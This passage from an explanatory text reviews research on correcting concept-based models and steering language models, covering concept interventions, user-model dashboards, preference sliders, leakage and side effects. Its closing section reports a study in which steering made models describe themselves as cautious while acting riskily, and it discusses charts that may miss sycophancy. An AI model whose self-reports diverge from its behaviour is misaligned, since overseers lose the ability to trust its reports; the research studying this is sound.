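An officer who doesn't know whether a concept applies should not have to enter a value. Collins and colleagues found that corrections on chest X-rays worked less well when an uncertain finding was recorded as 0, the same value as an absent one.

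### When the person is wrong

In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), supplying the true values of 18 concepts raised accuracy on skin images by 8.8 points to 82.8%, while supplying wrong values made the diagnoses steadily worse. The paper presents this as a strength because it shows that the diagnosis depends on the concepts, but it also means that a doctor who corrects concepts carelessly can make diagnoses much worse.

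The damage from wrong corrections depends partly on the training data. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately entered wrong concept values into models that classify birds. A few wrong values only slightly reduced the performance of a model trained on clean concept labels. They reduced it much more when the researchers had randomly flipped some of the training labels.

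Their results also cast doubt on how much careless labelling a bank can tolerate. Random labelling errors did little harm on the artificial images of Schmalwasser and colleagues, but on images of real birds, flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. With 40% of the labels flipped, correcting every concept raised accuracy to only 53%, compared with 74% for the model with clean labels and no corrections.

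One response to fallible correctors is to ask them only when they are likely to do better than the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the model an extra option for each concept, which is to hand the question to a person. If the model answers, it pays a penalty of 1 when it is wrong. If it asks, it pays a fixed cost λ for the person's time, plus 1 when the person is wrong. On average, asking is therefore worthwhile when

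chance that the model is wrong > λ + chance that the person is wrong

The table applies this rule to a freelancer's application, with λ = 0.1 and invented error rates.

| Concept | Model wrong | Officer wrong | Average penalty for asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Ask the officer |
| High debt | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | Keep the model's value |
| Long credit history | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Keep the model's value |

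The officer judges credit history better than the model does, but not by enough to justify the time. The policies described earlier chose the next question based mostly on the model's uncertainty and the effect on the output. This rule also depends on how reliable the person is.

The model isn't given these error rates in advance. It learns when to request a person's answer by training on past cases that include both that answer and the true value. Training can't minimise the number of mistakes directly, so it uses a smoother penalty. One part of the penalty is lower when the model gives the true value, and another is lower when it requests an answer in cases where the person was right. The model can learn to hand over the final decision in the same way.

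In one example, the model correctly identified the species of a sparrow partly hidden by grass after querying five of its 112 concepts. Without the answers, it would have been wrong. But across the whole set of birds, when the answers came from simulated people who made mistakes about the concepts, the model did no better than one that never queried them.

The results were better on everyday photographs, for which the list of concepts was too short to distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for asking people, the model left about 18% of the final answers to them, and together they were right 98.4% of the time. With a high penalty, accuracy fell to about 83%. The dataset contained real people's answers for the final labels, but Pugnana and colleagues had to assume that people never got a concept wrong. *DeCoDe* (2025) adds the option of combining the person's judgment with the model's,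 on the grounds that people are not always the safer choice.

A bank could train such a system on its officers' past answers, but it could not do this for the translator, who has none. If biased labels marked every freelancer's income as unsteady, they would do further harm by making officers who disagreed look unreliable, and the model would learn not to ask those officers.

### Building a control that people use well

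The people in all these studies were assisted users, not decision subjects, so the results apply more to the bank's officer than to the translator. The translator knows her own income better than most participants knew sparrows, and she has a stronger reason to check it. But she would probably use the control only once, with no chance to practise, whereas the doctors and Blackjack players made fewer changes as they got used to the model.

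Before designing an interface, the bank should run the test recommended earlier on past applications. If true concept values improve the model by less than one point, as with the emails, a better interface won't help, and the bank should first add the missing concepts or retrain f.

The control is most likely to be useful when people doubt their own judgment of the case but can judge the concepts. Without support, participants were nearly as accurate on birds as on emails, but felt much less sure. Across all groups, they gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their answers on emails and 12% on birds. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may feel as sure as the people reading emails did, and ignore the concepts for the same reason.

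An easy way to test whether people can judge a concept is to have two people label the same items independently and see how often they agree. Two members of Bogani and colleagues' team did this with the items they had shown to participants. They agreed on 90% of the concept labels for birds but only 74% for emails. Two officers could do the same with fifty old applications. If they often disagree about "steady income", the bank needs a clearer definition, such as "yearly income stayed within 15% of its average for three years". An officer and the translator can both check that against tax returns.

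For a concept like this, buttons for "yes", "no" and "can't tell" are better than a slider. Where the strength of the evidence matters, the officer can enter a percentage, but the box should start empty instead of at 50. The screen should also separate testing a value from correcting it. An officer should be able to see what would happen if the translator had high debt, without leaving a false value in the translator's file.

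People also need to see what a value is based on. In *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025), a language model extracted 12,532 facts relevant to treatment from the records of 100 cancer patients, and a clinician changed 260 of them, or 2.1%. In one error, the system listed a patient aged 56 at diagnosis as over 65. It had given the date of birth as its reason, so anyone could spot the mistake by working out the patient's age. The low rate of changes doesn't show how many errors the clinician missed.

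Letting people edit a model's concepts may be worthwhile even if it hardly improves their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis of the bird experiment, Bogani and colleagues examined cases where the model's answer was right but some of its concepts were wrong. As the number of wrong concepts rose, people who could not edit became less willing to accept the answer, compared with those who could. The effect was small, but it suggests that people may trust a correct answer less when they see a wrong concept value they can't fix.

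A bank can't rely on officers to use the control unprompted, since a third of participants never used it and even the bird group left two thirds of the errors uncorrected. It should prompt them to make a specific check. Before the model refuses the translator, for example, the officer should have to confirm or correct "steady income", the one value that could change the result, and note which document she used.

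## How people use concept controls in chatbots and writing tools

In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, this exchange led Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg to ask what else a chatbot assumes about its user. Their group at Harvard then built the dashboard mentioned earlier, which lets people see and change a chatbot's user model. It was probably the first tool to come close to giving affected users their own concept control.

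### A panel that shows what the chatbot assumes

The dashboard, a panel beside the chat window, shows what the probes read from the chatbot's activations about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It updates during the conversation. Mentioning a transistor radio, for example, might change the estimated age to "older adult". A user who disagrees can pin an attribute to another value, and the program then steers the replies towards that value.

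Suppose the translator asks such a chatbot which banks lend to freelancers, and the panel shows her socioeconomic status as low. She could pin it to "middle", ask again and compare the two lists. In an ordinary chat window, she would have no reason to suspect that the first list left anything out.

Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for reading and control because a model's activations depend on what it is about to write. For the reading probes, they ended each training conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at the last token. The model's estimate is easy to read there because it is about to name an age. In a real conversation, the model is about to do something else, such as suggest a restaurant or explain a tax form, so they trained the control probes on activations from the end of the user's message, just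 before the reply.

The user's age is harder to read there because it is mixed with all the other information needed for the reply. But a vector found at that point suits the activations the program has to change. This probably explains why the control probes for gender were slightly less accurate than the reading probes but better at changing the answers.

In the user study, 19 people asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window, a dashboard they could only read and one they could also change. After six turns, the user model was right 78% of the time, though its accuracy differed between men and women. A wrong value on the dashboard can come from an error in the chatbot's internal model of the user or from an error in the probe that reads it, and the user can't tell which. If the probe is wrong, she would be correcting an assumption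 the chatbot never made.

Seven participants said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Some disliked the thought of an AI analysing them, but one said that if the user model was always there, they would "rather see it and be able to adjust it". Chen and colleagues report that the dashboard gave people a stronger sense of control and helped them find biased answers. They didn't measure whether anyone got better advice, or whether pinning an attribute worked better than telling the chatbot the same information.

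Correcting a chatbot in conversation may not stop it from stereotyping a user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that language models kept relying on stereotypes about some users even after those users said which group they belonged to. Steering with a probe's weights moved the model's representation towards the group the user named. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied five models and found that removing the internal signal of a demographic cue often worked better than asking the model to ignore demographics.

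But whether they could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute. A panel with four separate controls may therefore make the attributes look more independent than they are in the model. If the translator pins her socioeconomic status, the chatbot may also change its estimate of her education.

In 2025, Viégas and Wattenberg took the dashboard to a workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple panel can hide complexity. They proposed testing such probes on real as well as synthetic conversations, giving users access to the traits a model infers about them, and creating incentives for companies to open their models. Weaver's account of the project describes no second user study.

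### Setting a preference instead of describing it

Most people who adjust a chatbot want different answers and don't care what it assumes about them. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) built controls for preferences such as budget or luxury. They had GPT-4o write answers for people at each end of a preference scale, trained probes to distinguish the two sets, and used the probes' weights as steering vectors. Then they measured how strongly they could steer each model before its text got worse. Users saw a scale from −100 to 100, which the program converted to the usable range of Gemma-2-9B, the model in the user study. A setting of 100 therefore meant the most luxury the model could express without its text getting worse, which may be more or less than a given user wants.

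They compared a chatbot that people could only prompt with three ways of setting the steering strength:

- *Select* gave people a slider, which they could move at any time.
- *Calibrate* showed them pairs of answers before the conversation and narrowed the range after each choice. Suppose the two answers have strengths of −50 and 50, and the user slightly prefers the second. The program raises the lower strength to the midpoint, 0, and shows a new pair. If she slightly prefers the second again, the lower strength becomes 25. Once the answers seem about equal to her, the program takes the average, here 37.5.
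- *Learn* inferred the strength from what people wrote. A complaint that a gift was too expensive moved it towards budget.

The study had 14 participants from the US and Canada, half of whom used language models daily. They first rated their preferences, then used each interface for one task: shopping for a gift, planning a holiday, choosing a restaurant or finding recipes. The researchers measured the preference expressed in an answer by comparing its wording with Yelp reviews, for example of cheap and expensive places. The table shows how closely the answers matched people's own ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It also shows how many people gave each interface their highest rating for future use.

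| Interface | Correlation with people's preferences | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.11 | 0 |
| Select | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibrate | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learn | 0.26 | 5 |

Calibration seems to have worked best, but the strengths it chose were almost unrelated to the preferences expressed in the answers (0.04, compared with 0.54 for the slider). For one participant, it chose a strong preference for budget gifts, but the participant disliked the suggestions and typed requests for designer options instead. The good match may therefore come as much from what people typed as from the calibration.

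The comparison with prompting is also weaker than it looks. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline gave people no help in describing what they wanted. The steering interfaces pushed answers along the same scale that the researchers measured, while someone who could only type might have cared more about another quality in a gift. The analysis also seems to treat the several replies each participant received as independent, which would overstate the certainty of a result from 14 people.

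Participants did not rate any of the steering interfaces significantly higher than prompting on satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of future use. They rated all three higher on how well they expected the chatbot to remember their preferences. Each person's favourite steering interface scored higher than prompting on satisfaction, but the highest of three ratings will tend to exceed a single rating even if all the interfaces are equally good.

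The interviews help explain why no interface won. People who liked the slider wanted to decide for themselves, and one liked using it to set one preference and discussing the rest. Those who preferred *Learn* found it natural to keep talking and let the program infer what they wanted. But *Learn* made one participant feel judged, and others wanted to edit what it had learned. *Calibrate* suited people who thought their preferences were stable and wanted to set them once. Participants also disagreed about whether a chatbot should remember preferences at all, and one wanted it to remember only certain things, keeping work and private life apart.

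### Sliders for changes people hadn't thought of

A designer chose the scales in both of these tools. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead derives them from the model's own answers to each prompt. The writing tool has the model answer the prompt 30 times and records the average activations for each answer. It then uses principal component analysis to find up to three directions in which these averages vary most. A second language model compares answers from the two ends of each direction and names it. For an urgent message about a system crash, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".

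The 16 participants all had experience with writing prompts, and 13 used AI for writing or editing every day. Each participant revised five short texts twice, once with the sliders and once by typing instructions. They chose one of the texts themselves, and the other four were assigned. Both methods used the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, and half the participants started with the sliders. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

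| Measure | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Average minutes per text | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Feeling of success | 6 | 6 |
| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind" | 5 | 6 |
| Felt more in control with this version | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders clearly made revising easier and faster. The last four rows show no significant difference between sliders and prompting in how successful and in control people felt, or in which version they would choose for themselves. Mallavarapu and Gu didn't have independent readers judge the texts, so the time saved could mean that people reached an equally good text sooner or that they settled for a worse one.

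All 16 participants said the sliders also suggested changes they wanted to make, and 15 of them would not have thought of most of these changes when typing instructions. One person wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the word until they saw a slider called "Dissonance".

People who preferred prompting valued the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted. The full tool also allows this, but the researchers told participants to rely on the sliders in order to test them separately. The sliders alone would often have been insufficient. In an earlier test of the same method, people asked for 245 style changes across 20 prompts, and the two strongest directions covered only about 44% of the kinds of change they wanted. Five of the 16 participants in the main study added their own slider by typing a name for it.

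It's less clear that the sliders have to come from the model's activations. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people the names of these sliders and names that a commercial chatbot had suggested for the same prompts. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but judged the individual names about equally useful (81% and 84%). DimSteer's names were more often both useful and unexpected. Nobody tried sliders based on the chatbot's suggestions, so much of the benefit may come from having sliders at all.

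If the translator were writing to the bank to contest the refusal, she could quickly make her letter more formal with a slider, but she would have to type in her income for the past six years.

### Showing people how their chatbot will behave

Some tools only display concepts. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before talking to it, about half saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree too readily). The program calculated the chart from the model's activations after the model had processed the instructions. Users could then rewrite the instructions and check the chart again.

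Before seeing the chart, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed from the chart on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the activations indicated. To test their measurements, the researchers had a language model write instructions for different levels of each trait. The scores followed those levels well for traits such as empathy, less well for sycophancy and poorly for making things up. Some of the differences between the predictions and the chart could therefore come from the measurements rather than from participants' misjudgements.

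The study can't show whether the chart improved people's predictions, because participants didn't predict the traits again after seeing it. They only rated how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour. The chart made no significant difference to those ratings, to how often people revised their instructions, or to the traits of their final chatbots.

People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more afterwards than the other group did, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. This is weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because they had already reported somewhat higher trust before seeing it, and trust didn't rise significantly more in one group than in the other. People still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

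A larger study by the same team, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), did measure people's judgments after they had seen a chart. In it, 246 people predicted six traits of a chatbot from its instructions, talked to it for ten minutes and then rated its behaviour. One group saw no chart, another saw a fixed chart, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message and recorded how each trait had changed. Both charts brought ratings closer to the scores calculated from the activations, and the updating chart did better than the fixed one when people judged the whole conversation. An earlier summary of the study, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (2026), adds that people without a chart grew more confident in their predictions without becoming more accurate.

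However, the researchers marked people's answers against the same scores that the charts displayed. A participant who copied the chart would have looked very accurate, whether or not the chatbot behaved as the chart indicated. The result shows that people can read and remember the charts. To show that participants also understand the chatbot better, the researchers would need independent readers to rate the conversations.

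This matters most for the traits that are hardest to measure. In simulated conversations, messages designed to make the chatbot more empathetic raised its empathy score by nearly 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Messages designed to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06 for an ordinary assistant and 0.14 for a role-playing character. The messages may have failed to make the chatbot flatter anyone, or the chart may have failed to detect the flattery. If the chart failed, a user who relied on it would have less reason to look for flattery herself.

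### Liking a control and benefiting from it

The table compares the four main studies. It separates what people felt from what the researchers measured, because the two often differed.

| Study | Did people understand the labels? | Did they gain control? | Did they get a better result? | Did they want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, dashboard | Familiar words, but no test of understanding | They felt more in control, and the controls changed answers in separate tests | Not measured | Some did, but others felt uneasy |
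| Bo and colleagues, preferences | Some found the numbers unclear | The slider changed answers, but people didn't feel significantly more in control | Answers matched preferences better than with a weak baseline, but satisfaction was similar | Yes, but they disagreed about which version |
| Mallavarapu and Gu, writing sliders | Mostly, though sliders had side effects | About as much as with prompting | Less time and effort, but no measure of text quality | Half would choose it for their own writing |
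| Karny and colleagues, trait chart | They found it helpful, but no test of understanding | No direct control, only a display | No measured difference in the chatbots | Yes, strongly |

The trait chart was very popular but had no measurable effect on the chatbots people designed. The writing sliders saved more than two minutes per text, yet only half the participants would choose them for their own writing. A company that asked users only whether they liked a control could easily keep the less useful one. It should also measure the results, for example by having people judge how well each answer meets the user's request without knowing which version produced it.

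People's comments suggest that the label is often the weakest part of a control. DimSteer's users mostly agreed that the sliders did what their names suggested, but were less sure that the sliders did nothing else. Thirteen of the 16 users used a view that marked every change in the text, and nine kept it open throughout the slider tasks. For one prompt, the tool offered a slider called "Tone". Users can't tell from that name what moving the slider to the right will do, but the tool compensates by showing sample text for each end.

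Numbers have the same problem because a user and a chatbot may interpret a point on the luxury scale differently, as one participant in Bo and colleagues' study pointed out. Calibration avoided this because people compared actual answers. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion about an interface for people without technical knowledge. Its designers found that existing tools overwhelmed users with choices of what to steer, so they simplified the controls and showed responses side by side. The most valuable use they found was creating a persona for a particular purpose, which expresses a preference rather than correcting a fact.

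A builder should therefore offer a few controls, show how each one changes the answer to the user's own question, and let her undo the change and keep typing instructions. A label for a fact about the user also needs a definition she can check. "Middle" socioeconomic status could refer to income, savings or education, so the translator can't know whether it is correct for her. "Yearly income between €30,000 and €60,000" would be much easier to correct, provided the model represents income that way.

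## Testing whether a correction changes the model's behaviour

Even a control with a clear label may not do what the label says. Suppose an officer sets the translator's "steady income" to true. The correction can fail in four ways:

- The approval estimate stays where it was.
- The estimate changes, but for a reason that has nothing to do with her income.
- Something else changes too, such as how the model answers questions about other customers.
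- The model now describes her income as steady but makes the same recommendation as before.

A demonstration on one or two applicants could easily miss all of these.

### When the output doesn't move

The bank can calculate what a correction will do if its classifier adds up weighted concepts, but with a language model it has to test the correction. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three open models towards 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty. They built each steering vector by subtracting one average of the model's activations from another, and had another model score the answers. Depending on the model, 15 to 20 of the 67 vectors did not reliably change the intended behaviour.

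A steering vector that works in one model may do nothing in another. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that many models showed no improvement under steering, and that performance sometimes got worse.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the effect of steering differs between inputs, and an average can hide these differences. If a correction raises the estimate by 20 points for half the applicants and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, the average is still a gain of 5 points. The bank should therefore count the cases in which the correction worked.

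### How a postcode gets into a debt score

Leakage can make a correction look successful when it isn't. Suppose that in the bank's past data, borrowers in the north of the city repaid less often than those in the south. Postcode isn't on the list of concepts, but a jointly trained model can still encode it by giving northern applicants slightly higher scores for "high debt". The numbers below are invented, and the weight on high debt is −1.5, as before.

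| Applicant | Predicted "high debt" | Contribution to the score | Contribution after correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, low debt | 0.3 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| South, low debt | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| North, high debt | 0.9 | −1.35 | −1.50 | −0.15 |
| South, high debt | 0.7 | −1.05 | −1.50 | −0.45 |

All four predictions are on the correct side of 0.5, so checking the concept's accuracy would reveal no errors. But an applicant loses 0.3 points for living in the north, regardless of her debts.

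The translator's value for high debt is 0.3, and she lives in the north. When an officer confirms that her debt is low, her approval estimate rises from 39% to 50%. If she lived in the south, it would have started at 46%. About 7 of the 11 points therefore come from dropping her postcode and only 4 from resolving the uncertainty about her debt, but the officer would see only that the correction helped.

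Here the leak makes the correction too generous. But if postcode helps to predict repayment, correcting the debt value also deletes useful information, which can make the model's estimates less accurate. This may be one reason the dermatologists' better concept values didn't improve the model's diagnoses.

Researchers define leakage using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's value for it and Y the outcome, the value leaks information about the outcome when

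I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The model's debt value contains more information about repayment than the applicant's actual debt does. A value can also leak information about another concept on the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that in practice researchers can only estimate these quantities.

The paper also describes two demonstrations from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image a model used to predict each concept, and found that a model could predict concepts accurately without relying only on the relevant parts. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concept values are probabilities or raw scores, f can get information from them about other concepts or the answer.

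Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the table, because northern and southern applicants with the same debts would get the same value. But it would also discard g's uncertainty, and it wouldn't help if postcode pushed some values across 0.5.

### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

People have the most reason to correct a model when an input is unlike its training data. For the bank, that might be an applicant whose clients pay through a new app. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared several designs, including concept embedding models, on such inputs. They created these inputs by, for example, adding random specks to photographs.

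With only a quarter of the bird concepts, an embedding model classified 74% of clean photographs correctly. When the researchers corrupted 5% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 24%. Corrections also helped much less on the corrupted photographs, and even after the researchers had corrected every concept, the model was much less accurate on them than on clean ones. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was equally accurate on both after the same corrections.

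In an ordinary bottleneck model, a correction replaces the predicted value with a fixed 0 or 1, so once every value is corrected, nothing from the noisy photograph reaches f. In an embedding model, setting "striped chest" to true selects the vector e⁺, which the model computed from the noisy photograph, so the noise can still reach f. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

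Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector that is the same for every input and adds a second vector computed from the input:

e = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × vector from the input

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy. At p = 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the input's vector, and at p = 0.5 it keeps none. This works because noisy inputs usually make the concept predictions less certain. On clean photographs, MixCEM was as accurate as the embedding model. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, its accuracy was 30% before any correction, and it benefited much more from corrections on noisy inputs.

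MixCEM would help the translator less if the bank's model were confidently wrong about her, because the entropy would be low and the model would keep nearly all the misleading information from her account history. The researchers also acknowledge that corrected models did not always regain their accuracy on clean inputs, and that an expert can't correct a concept the noise has made unrecognisable.

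They also propose a minimum standard that any builder could adopt. After a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best prediction anyone could make from the corrected concepts alone. A bank could approximate this test by training a small model on only those concepts and comparing its accuracy with the full model's. If the full model is less accurate, the rest of the applicant's data is making its predictions worse. MixCEM met the standard nearly everywhere on four of the six tasks, but fell short on everyday objects and, briefly, on celebrity faces.

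### Does leakage have to be removed?

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all of it is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model with no concept for scales, for instance, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the output some other way.

In this view, leakage is harmless, or "benign", under two conditions. The parts of the model outside the concepts must keep all the useful information that the concepts don't capture (*sufficiency*). The model's information about each concept must be in the part that a correction replaces (*localisation*). To encourage both, training also penalises wrong answers given when every concept is set to its true value.

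The evidence comes mainly from bird-classification models with only 22 concepts. One model also had 500 extra units that could encode any information. When trained with the penalty, it was 73.3% accurate before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model without extra units. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the one with extra units remained more accurate throughout a series of corrections.

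It also seemed to use the concepts similarly to the bottleneck model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs each model weighted most heavily. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two bottleneck models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, while a model with extra units but no penalty shared only 2.0 with the bottleneck model.

The main objections to leakage are that it makes corrections unpredictable, prevents people from reconstructing the model's reasoning from the concepts, and lets the model exploit accidental patterns in the data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models barely respond to corrections, but replies that the training penalty can fix this. On the second objection, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that any model with an incomplete list of concepts explains its answers only partly, and that a partial explanation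 is still useful. The paper calls the third objection legitimate and doesn't try to refute it, since all neural networks have that problem.

Four months later, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proved that the two conditions are not enough. A model can satisfy localisation exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, while true corrections still increase its error by any amount.

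This can happen when f has learned to compensate for g's mistakes. Suppose g overstates the debts of northern applicants by 0.2, and the extra units add 0.3 to their scores to make up for it. When an officer corrects the debt value, the model still adds the 0.3, and the estimate becomes too high.

The training penalty covers only the case where someone has corrected every concept, but an officer usually corrects one or two. Verghese and colleagues built 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and, for each list, trained models with extra units. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

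Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that makes the answer worse, lowered this to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%. The percentages overstate the problem because they count any rise in error, however small. The second penalty also cut the average size of the worst rise by about 93%. Both kinds of harm became more common as the list left out more of what mattered to the answer.

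For sorting photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga has the better case, since few people would give up 26 points of accuracy to avoid leakage. The gap would probably be smaller for a bank that chose its concepts for their relevance to repayment. The explanation for a loan decision also has to be true, which these experiments didn't measure. If the translator's postcode affects her result through a value labelled "high debt", the bank has given her a false explanation, even if the model is accurate and responds well to corrections. The bank should therefore treat leakage as a fault when it comes from a characteristic that must not affect the decision. It should also test any model with extra units on partial corrections as well as full ones.

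### When other behaviour changes too

Steering a language model nearly always changes more than the intended behaviour. Ong and colleagues scored every steered answer on all 67 behaviours, using prompts that ranged from coding questions to angry customer complaints. Steering vectors that worked also significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, depending on the model. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

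Many of these side effects have a common cause. A single pattern, ranging from long, helpful answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in them. A builder should therefore check first whether steered answers have become longer or shorter, and what they now include or leave out.

Comparing vectors is a poor substitute for measuring their effects. The similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so it isn't safe to assume, as builders sometimes do, that two vectors pointing in unrelated directions won't interfere with each other. Similarity also can't show when one vector affects a second differently from how the second affects the first. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Ong and colleagues also developed a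 way to forecast whether a large side effect will strengthen or weaken a behaviour. It was right 68% to 78% of the time, which is good enough to choose what to test first but not to replace the test.

A correction's effects on safety need separate checks. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering one safety-related behaviour changed others, and that social behaviours and moral judgments changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. These changes exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5% on the other two models.

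Side effects also weaken the case for steering over prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma models. It measured how clearly the answers expressed a concept, along with fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. This includes Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which had done well against prompting on earlier benchmarks. When the prompts were in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A bank whose customers write in several languages should therefore test corrections in each language.

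Several controls used together can have effects that none of them has alone. Many builders rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. They therefore expect that scaling up a vector strengthens the same concept, and that adding two vectors produces both concepts at once.

Hewitt found counterexamples to both expectations. The vector mentioned earlier, which steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, contradicts the first. He contradicted the second by training two vectors that each steered well towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. A companion note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues that the layers of a language model add their results together, but that this gives builders much less to rely on than true linearity would.

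Hewitt's experiments show that a vector's effect at one strength is a poor guide to its effect at another. One could object that he trained his vectors to behave this way and that vectors found by subtracting averages may be more predictable. He replies that averages are no more natural and that trained vectors steer better anyway. His experiments don't show how often an ordinary vector would go wrong, and he accepts that some directions may be linear. Four sliders with five settings each have 625 combinations, so a builder should test the extremes and a random sample of the rest, or let people use only one slider at a time.

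### When the model's words change but its choices don't

If the bank steers its language model towards "steady income", the quickest check is to ask the model whether the translator's income is steady. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to rely on the answer.

Researchers steered four open models to be more or less willing to take risks. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player can earn more by turning over another card or pumping up a balloon further, but may lose by going too far. They measured what the models said about themselves with two questionnaires designed for people. The models played the games and answered the questionnaires in separate sessions, with the same steering vector added at the same layers and strength. The researchers counted an effect only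 if it was clearly larger than the effects of random vectors.

The table shows how often each kind of vector had such an effect, counting every combination of method, model and game or questionnaire.

| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as to flip as many cards as possible | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own risky and cautious choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
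| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Vectors built from descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks, even with stronger steering. The vectors that changed behaviour and those that changed self-descriptions pointed in largely separate directions.

Instructions seemed to change both, but mostly through their wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these vectors that reflected cues such as "as many as possible", only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. The vectors built from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect. But even these had only 7% of their effect in the other game, so a vector that makes a model bolder in the card game may barely change how it plays the balloon game.

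The researchers could also make a model's description of its own risk-taking contradict its behaviour. They combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description, and reversed the second. The description and the behaviour then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model sound cautious while it acted recklessly.

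This study covers one trait in four fairly small models, and it tests single decisions rather than long tasks. The gap may also be smaller when training rather than steering has changed the behaviour. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes a Gemma model that could report its own risk tolerance after researchers trained it to choose risky or safe options.

Other work suggests treating self-reports with caution. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* compared the preferences that models stated with those implied by their decisions in medical diagnosis. Many models had significant weaknesses in reporting their own preferences and in adopting a user's when prompted to. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad found that when models were steered, their reports about their own states shifted with the example answers in the prompt.

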